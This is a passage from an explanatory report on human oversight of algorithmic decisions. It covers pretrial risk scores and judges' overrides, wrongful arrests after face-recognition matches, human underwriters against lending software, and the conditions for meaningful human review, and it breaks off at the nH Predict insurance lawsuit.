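Reforms that included the PSA have had success in other places, but not necessarily because of the score. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that one set of reforms led to more releases before trial, with no evidence of more missed hearings or new charges. Most of the change in release conditions came at a step before anyone had completed the PSA report, so judges' access to the score could have had only a small effect on the conditions they set.

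### Comparing the judge with the score

The trial shows what happened when commissioners saw the PSA, but not whether the county would do better by following it automatically. Nobody can observe how a defendant who stays in jail would have behaved on a signature bond, just as nobody can observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem.

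A judge choosing between a signature bond and cash bail can make two kinds of error. She can set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Only the second kind is visible. Even so, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can measure the change in both. The number of unnecessary cash bail decisions is

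people who would have behaved well on a signature bond − people who received one and did behave well.

The first term is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance alone decided which hearings included the PSA. Subtracting one group's result from the other's therefore cancels it out.

Suppose a judge sees the score for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and gives 750 in each group a signature bond. Without the score, 580 of the 750 behave well and 170 do not. With it, 590 behave well and 160 do not. The score has led to ten fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions, whether 760 or 800 in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. The judge has also released ten fewer people who went on to misbehave, which makes 20 fewer errors in total. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would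 fail if, for example, she told a defendant his score and this changed how he behaved.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from an interim dataset, about 40% of the trial's cases. They first compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
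| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with 70% of the PSA's recommendations when she had not seen them and about three quarters when she had, an increase of less than six percentage points. Her high rate of agreement therefore does not show that she depended on it heavily. Seeing the recommendations did not make her decisions measurably more accurate, as none of the differences in either kind of error was statistically significant. It was also not clear that she was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

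The PSA alone is harder to assess, because no defendant in the trial had bail set without a judge. When the judge set cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, they found that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. It would not clearly have made fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which a defendant who needed cash bail gets a signature bond.

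Whether the judge or the PSA decides better depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail decision is compared with the outcome bail is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours her even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. The evidence did not clearly favour the PSA at any weighting between 0.01 and 100, though the comparison was often inconclusive for white and female defendants.

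The judge may have done better because she learned something at the hearing that was not in the PSA, or simply because she was more lenient. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when she had not seen the PSA. The county might have closed much of the gap by making its recommendations more lenient, without any human judgment about individual defendants. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, in which the researchers could observe all the information available to judges. That should make it easier to tell such explanations apart.

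Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and prompted it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It too set far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only a dozen facts about each person, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

They then looked for the cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found for Dane County was to withhold it for most defendants and show it only for those with high scores and the violence flag. Even that rule lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

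### When judges override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined overrides by many judges. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes the data as covering pretrial decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. Studies of this kind use the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, rather than randomising who sees a score. Some judges release many more people than others. Because each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, the behaviour of people released by lenient judges shows how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

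Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. By the joint-accuracy formula described earlier, a reviewer who is as likely to override a right output as a wrong one lowers the accuracy of any tool that is right more than half the time.

But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, which the average across all judges doesn't show. If a court banned overrides, it would lose these judges' better decisions, but if it encouraged every judge to override, it would get more mistakes from the rest. It could try to learn which judges do well and why, but it would need years of records, and judges may not welcome being ranked against software.

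This finding does not necessarily conflict with Dane County's, because the scores, judges and methods all differed. Dane County may have had unusually good commissioners, or an unusually poor tool to compare them with.

Electoral pressure also affects when judges override algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A defendant's freedom could therefore depend on how close the hearing was to an election, with no clear gain in safety. Voters can hold judges accountable, but they can see a released defendant who commits a crime far more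 easily than a detained one who would have caused no trouble.

In Kentucky, lenient recommendations seem to have made judges more willing to release defendants. Judges there already saw each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for cases with risk scores below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions had not.

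The judges had no new information about the defendant's risk, so something else must have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to a judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say that she followed the system's advice. This may help defendants whom she would otherwise have detained out of caution. But it also suggests that the judge used the recommendation to share the blame, which is a problem for anyone who expects a human reviewer to secure accountability.

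### Good reasons to depart from an accurate score

A judge who overrides a risk score at sentencing has not necessarily mispredicted the defendant's risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the adoption of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. An earlier version, a 2019 discussion paper, found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before and those with low scores received shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Virginia had told its judges that the scores were supposed to reduce the prison population, but the abstract of a lecture by Stevenson reports no net fall in incarceration (Harvard Data Science Initiative [HDSI], 2021).

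Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge who does this may understand the risk well. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. But youth raises a defendant's risk score, which is a prediction of future crime. A sentence must also reflect what he did and how far he was responsible for it.

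*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* says that sentencing has several aims that are hard to measure, such as balancing retribution and mercy. Bail judges have a narrower task, mainly predicting how defendants will behave before trial. Poor overrides at a bail hearing are therefore harder to excuse than poor predictions at sentencing.

Even at a bail hearing, though, the same score can justify different decisions. The same paper cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of missing a court date, but one would lose his job if detained and the other has no job. A judge who releases only the first has not contradicted the score, because it does not measure what he would lose if detained. If she also knows that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, she has a reason to think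 the score overstates his risk.

A judge can cite "other aims" to justify almost any decision. The lecture abstract also mentions racial disparities, both in the Virginia scores and in how judges applied them. Sentencing records can show that a judge was more lenient to one group than to another with the same scores, but not whether she acted from mercy or prejudice. Her stated reasons would help, which is a practical argument for Abrahamson's requirement to put them on the record, though people do not always know or admit their real reasons.

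### From a face match to an arrest

Police use AI earlier in a case, when there may be no suspect yet. Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. A detective is then supposed to check whether any of them belongs to the person in the picture.

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence looked fake and refused, so he left. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, police detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a clear image of the man's face from the bank's cameras through face-recognition software. The software linked the image to a police photograph and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer accepted the match and, for reasons that are not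 on record, concluded that the profile belonged to the man in the police photograph, Alain Vizcay Osorio.

Judging by the images filed in the case, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed. In the criminal complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. A court issued a warrant based on the complaint. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved that he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

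Several people could have stopped this after Kilmer made his comparison. But anyone reading the complaint would have seen only a detective's statement that he recognised a face, not that the identification had started with software. Adding reviewers did not help, because each of them relied on the first. The teller, who had the licence in her hand, did better than any of them.

Florence police already had a policy that should have prevented the arrest. Under it, face recognition could provide leads but could not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. Osorio sued Kilmer, and in November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*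 (2026). He also held that, at this stage, Kilmer does not have qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

Meredith had to take Osorio's allegations as true for this decision, so they remain unproven. The ruling still gives detectives a stronger reason to investigate than the policy did, because those who don't may now have to answer for it personally.

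### Why a second look at the face is a weak check

Other cases went wrong in much the same way. In 2025, police in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

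A figure like 85% usually measures how similar two images are. A busy detective could easily misread it as an 85% chance that they show the same person.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The only other investigative step Reason identified was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. Police arrested another man, Robert Dillon, over an attempted child abduction although he lived 300 miles away. In a lawsuit on his behalf, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains why a line-up adds little to a face recognition match. Software that searches for similar faces will return an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Police then place him among people chosen because they resemble him rather than the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face is likely to pick the same person as the software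 because he looks like the culprit.

The size of the database makes this worse. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to deceive both the software and a witness, a search of a million photographs would turn up about ten such people, even if the culprit was not in the database. The witness's agreement would then be almost no evidence that police had the right person. The same objection applies to a detective who compares the photographs, and to a second detective. This limits what the EU can achieve by requiring two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

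Evidence unrelated to the face is much more useful. In Fargo, North Dakota, police investigating bank fraud identified Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. The officer in charge seems to have relied on the facial recognition match and a comparison with her social media and licence photograph, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Lipps spent months in jail and lost her house, her car and her dog. Her bank records showed she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She, Richardson and Osorio all had records placing them in another state, and police could have looked for such records before arresting them.

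By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Richardson and Dillon, whom US police had arrested since 2019 after a false face recognition match. The real number is probably higher, since defendants may never learn that software identified them, and innocent people may plead guilty to get out of jail. These cases show that the human check can fail completely, but they can't show how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person, because nobody has published a reliable total of correct arrests for comparison.

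Rules remain patchy. When Biometric Update reported on Lipps, North Dakota had no legislation on the use of AI in police investigations. Fargo's police chief said his department did not have face recognition but could use federal systems. A rule that covered only departments that own the software would therefore miss those that ask others to run a search. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the Florida arrests to police who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate independently. Florence's policy prohibited this, but a detective apparently did it anyway. A more effective rule might require police who apply for a warrant to disclose the search and say what they did to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime, so that the judge could check this information.

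## Lenders and banks: human overrides and control of models

About 90% of US car loans go through the dealer, who sends the buyer's application to several lenders electronically. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how a lender then decides. The lender gets a credit report, which usually includes a FICO score (a widely used US credit score), and calculates its own score. Software compares the lender's limits with these scores, the applicant's debts and income, and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. The software then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to an underwriter.

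An application goes to the underwriter if its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if the data are incomplete or inconsistent. She doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation. She judges the application herself under the lender's guidelines, and may call the dealer to clear up a discrepancy. She can approve it on condition that the buyer makes a larger down payment, finds a guarantor or chooses a cheaper car. She can also consider things that a score handles badly. For example, a bankruptcy usually stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, but she may see that the applicant's finances have recovered since.

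Under this arrangement, human reviewers mostly see the applicants in the middle. The software rejects many people with low scores or heavy debts before anyone looks at their applications, although they may be the keenest to speak to someone. Lenders in the EU have less freedom to work this way, since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling limits heavy reliance on an automated score. In the US, Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost all their car loans, while Nissan's finance arm still underwrites more than half by hand and Fifth Third Bank underwrites all of its own that way.

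### Underwriters against software

After launching an automated underwriting system in 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders randomly assigned about two million applications to the software or to its underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) found that the software's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, against 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The software's default rate was also 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8%, lower, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans to these risky borrowers defaulted.

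The software also set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher than underwriters did, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest. An applicant who expected to repay might reasonably have preferred an underwriter.

Underwriters did especially badly where they had a reason to get around the lender's rules. If a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Because several lenders compete for each loan, an underwriter who wanted to win could make a more attractive offer just below that limit. In this range, underwriters lent to riskier people than the software did and charged them less. After three, years the default rate was 8 percentage points lower on the software's loans than on the underwriters'.

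The underwriters fell further behind the model on complicated applications, where one might expect human judgment to help most. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

The experiment took place in a stable economy. Khoei studied the COVID-19 pandemic, when a model trained on earlier loans was likely to go wrong because government relief had temporarily raised credit scores and many borrowers were about to lose their jobs. At Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance arms, software became more likely to make the decision once an applicant's credit score passed certain thresholds, so Khoei compared borrowers just above these thresholds with similar borrowers just below them. Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans defaulted at about the same rate. Among loans made after it began, automated loans were 14.3 percentage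 points more likely to default within three years.

That estimate is hard to believe, because only 2.7% of the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. Passing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points. To account for this, the method scales up a small difference in defaults, which also magnifies any error. Khoei's second comparison is more plausible. Three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods, although the two groups had different customers.

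Underwriters seem to have become more cautious during the pandemic, granting smaller and shorter loans, while the software's decisions changed little. The gap between the two narrowed later, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data. Lenders that still had underwriters shifted only 2.6% of their loans from software to manual review, because the underwriters had little spare time and training new ones takes too long. A lender that wants human judgment in a crisis therefore has to keep paying underwriters in ordinary years, when software may do the job better.

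### Letting lenders depart from the score

Underwriters can add little to software's credit assessments if they have only the information it uses. An experiment with suppliers that let business customers pay later shows what people can add when they know more. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company whose neural network gave each customer a credit score and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 they gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit, with instructions to use it to add their own expertise and private information.

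Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests their most valuable knowledge was about customers the model had underrated.

Almost all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference, perhaps because the model already had access to most of what the supplier knew. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider had more late payments. They may have accepted this to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's. If so, they overrode the model because they wanted something it was not designed to predict, much as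 a judge may be lenient to a young defendant even though she understands the risk.

The suppliers without a slider could also depart from the recommended limit to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, AI made them from 2021, and since mid-2023 an officer has had the final say on the AI's recommendation. The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables to propose whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application to an officer at random, who spends about half an hour online with the applicant and records the reasons for the decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value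 of Man in AI + Man*, measured what the officer added to each loan approved in 2024:

value added = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent.

The officers added value on average, mainly by changing the size of the loan. They added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help him or why he had been in a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they were likely to be tired, at the busiest hours or around national holidays. These effects were modest. The largest was about a quarter of the typical variation in value added, which was about 6% of the amount lent.

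In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on their loans' performance as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, home-town ties and similar conflicts did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans, so they could not tell whether the officers turned away the right people. The AI's profit is also an estimate, because no borrower could receive both versions of a loan.

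In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm made better loan decisions together than either did alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and the improvement came from correcting a small number of its errors. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the joint-accuracy formula would predict.

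The evaluators were best at spotting errors when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, for example by recommending refusal when most of the factors it highlighted favoured approval. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. They approved creditworthy applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing risky approvals. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis described earlier, so they may help only when they expose a flaw that the reviewer can recognise. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) similarly found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company decided best when they had both plenty of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. This combination also reduced gender bias.

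Customers may be more willing to follow advice when a banker is involved, even if she doesn't improve it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it when she was involved, especially when the decision was risky. A belief that she had improved the advice could not explain this. Customers ended up better off because they were more willing to follow the advice, but the same willingness would have cost them money if the AI had been bad.

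### Who gets refused

Discretion lets underwriters use their knowledge of an applicant, but it also lets their personal feelings influence the decision. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that from 2009 to 2015, US lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants. Algorithmic lenders showed no such difference, although minority borrowers still paid more for their loans.

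The US government's Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small firms during the pandemic, provides stronger evidence that human bias contributed to racial disparities in lending. Private lenders chose which firms to serve but bore no credit risk, so fear of default should not have influenced them. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their procedures, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Part of the increase came from automation making small loans worthwhile and helping banks reach new areas, and part came from removing biased people from the decision.

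Human bias may account for little of the racial gap in recent mortgage refusals. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that the risk factors they could observe explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap. Risk factors they could not observe directly explained at least part of the rest. The automated systems in their data did not use race but still approved minority applicants less often, because these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their assets. Removing human underwriters would not narrow a gap that arises in this way.

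### Why banks control the model as well

A fault in a credit model affects every application the model scores, and defaults may take a year or more to appear. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a group of borrowers will default, but the true figure is 7.5%. An underwriter who approves 20 of these loans expects one default and will probably see one or two, so she can't tell from them that the prediction is wrong. Someone who looks at 2,000 such loans will see about 150 defaults instead of 100, which is far too many to be chance.

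Banks therefore test and supervise the model itself. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many relied on models that badly underestimated how much losses would pile up together, and few people had the independence to challenge them. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. According to the American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, every model under this standard had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and continuing checks. In lending, the main controls work roughly as follows.

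| Control | What the bank does | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its models, what they are for and which decisions they feed | An old score still influences credit limits after everyone has forgotten it |
| Independent validation | Has people who did not build the model test its logic, data and predictions | The developers tested it only on borrowers whom the bank had accepted |
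| Monitoring | Compares predictions with actual defaults, and overrides with their results | The model becomes less accurate as the economy changes |
| Limits on use | Restricts the model to loans for which someone has tested it | A car-loan model starts to decide small-business loans |
| Named owner | Makes one person responsible for the model's performance | Each department assumes that another is watching it |

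These controls protect applicants who never reach an underwriter, but they cannot replace underwriters. A validator with a year of results could find that the model underrates people with old bankruptcies, but would not know that a particular applicant has since paid off his debts.

Lu argues that banks should decide who may override the model and when, and regularly check how underwriters' overrides change the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A lender has the records to do this for the loans it grants, but few hospitals or courts have such records.

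### What regulators ask of banks

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the three main US bank regulators, replaced the 2011 framework. The new guidance is OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it still covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from vendors. It also replaces a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring.

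The new guidance recommends that banks match their controls to their size and risks. Regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it is also relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. A small bank with a simple scorecard may well benefit from less paperwork, but an applicant who is refused credit cannot rely on the guidance as assurance that anyone has validated the model.

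The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance still covers credit models based on machine learning, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. If an AI agent reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to a credit model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, even though a mistake by the agent could easily cause the lender to refuse the application.

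American Banker's columnist accepts that the old framework did not fit large language models, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. When several agents work together, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The columnist still expects examiners to ask banks how they control such systems. In April the regulators said they planned to issue a request for information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and does not give banks instructions.

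On 7 October 2026 Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines specifically on AI. They make boards accountable for their institutions' use of AI and ask for human oversight. Institutions are also responsible for AI that they obtain from third parties, such as a credit model that a bank buys from a vendor. The guidelines take effect in phases in 2027 and 2028. The draft that MAS published in November 2025 covered generative AI and AI agents, which the US regulators left out. It also proposed an inventory of AI uses and stricter controls for those that could do more harm.

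MAS guidelines are not law either, and breaking them is not an offence. But MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses how risky an institution is, so the guidelines have more force than guidance that banks have been promised they can ignore without criticism. The Singaporean approach also gives the board a reason to find out whether human oversight works. Boards may not do so, since a director could easily settle for a report showing that an officer signs every decision.

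### When a neutral model has unequal effects

A bank can validate a model thoroughly and still use it to refuse one racial group far more often than another. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented through Regulation B, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. For decades, the regulation included disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects even if it did not intend to discriminate. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed disparate-impact liability from it.

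Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants who attended colleges whose former students often default. The model does not use race, but Black applicants are more likely to have attended such colleges. Under the old approach, a rejected applicant could first show that the college factor disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need for it. Even if the lender did so, the applicant could win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have met the same need. Under the new rule, the applicant has to show that the lender intended to discriminate, for example by choosing the college factor as a stand-in for race.

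Supporters of the change, including the CFPB, argue that the Act prohibits discrimination against an applicant and does not mention effects, unlike other civil rights laws that the Supreme Court has read more broadly. They also worry that a lender threatened with lawsuits over statistical gaps will manage its approvals by race, which the law is meant to prevent. Critics reply that Congress had the effects test in mind when it extended the Act to race in 1976. They add that a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so a rule that depends on intent will miss much of the harm that software does.

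The critics' second point seems especially strong for credit models. A loan officer who dislikes Black applicants may reveal it in an email, but a model that has learned from old data to disfavor them leaves no such evidence. Refused applicants still have a right to a notice giving the main reasons, but that notice cannot show how the model treats other applicants. Federal credit law also now gives lenders less reason to look for a fairer model that predicts defaults just as well.

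Borrowers still have some protection. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and courts may disagree with the CFPB about what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. For car and student loans, though, state law may now offer borrowers the best protection.

In July 2025, before the federal rule changed, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over alleged violations of consumer protection and fair lending laws. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Because the case was settled, no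 court decided whether the allegations were true.

Campbell also objected that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by humans. If she was right, adding more human review of the same kind would have been a poor remedy, because the models already reflected the underwriters' habits. The settlement instead required Earnest to set up written policies and governance for its models, test them for unfair results and report to the attorney general. These requirements cover more than the federal guidance for banks does. The guidance doesn't count simple rules with no statistical theory behind them as models, so it might not cover a rule that automatically rejects people for their immigration status.

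## When human review is real and when it is only formal

Even if a bank requires an underwriter to sign off on every loan, she may not examine the applications. Her signature looks the same whether she spent ten minutes on a file or never opened it. To tell whether the review was real, one has to look at her working conditions and the results of her decisions.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

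Causal power means a reviewer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and a manager's instructions can also leave her without a real choice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could officially change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

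Epistemic access means the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the effects of intervening. To oversee the haemorrhage tool, a radiologist must see the scan but does not need to understand the tool's mathematics.

A reviewer has self-control if she can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lack it if she is exhausted, or if her job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that almost never need help.

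An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system's high rankings of applicants of colour may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the system worse.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. On their view, if an organisation gives a reviewer no power or no information, she is not morally responsible for the result, even if the organisation puts her name on it. Reviewers seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

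The definition doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and reviewing a loan application require different amounts. This makes it hard to confirm in advance that a reviewer meets the conditions. A radiologist misled by a false mark lacked the knowledge she needed for that scan, but her hospital would have said beforehand that she had it. The conditions are more useful for ruling out real review, because if a reviewer clearly lacks one of them, her review is nominal regardless of her job description.

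### Time and incentives

A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has 9.6 minutes for each case if she has 50, and about 58 seconds if she has 500. Fifty-eight seconds may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but not to read a loan application.

Suppose an underwriter needs four minutes to read a file. She can read 120 in an eight-hour day, so if she has to sign 500 a day, she signs at least 380 without reading them. If she catches 40% of the errors in the files she reads, and the unread files contain errors just as often, she catches less than 10% of the errors overall. Even an underwriter who caught every error in the files she read would miss about three quarters of the total.

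Incentives mostly affect a reviewer's intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued. According to the EDPS, many staff processed notices without proper review, although in theory they had the power and understanding to stop the wrong ones.

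Reviewers can put their employer's interests before fairness even when managers set no targets. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

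Asking reviewers to account for their decisions can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report on every override may let a wrong output through because she fears she could not justify changing it. At 50 cases a day, a ten-minute report would also take the time she needs for another case. An organisation could reduce this imbalance between overrides and approvals by also asking her to justify a random sample of her approvals.

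### The nH Predict lawsuit

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care.

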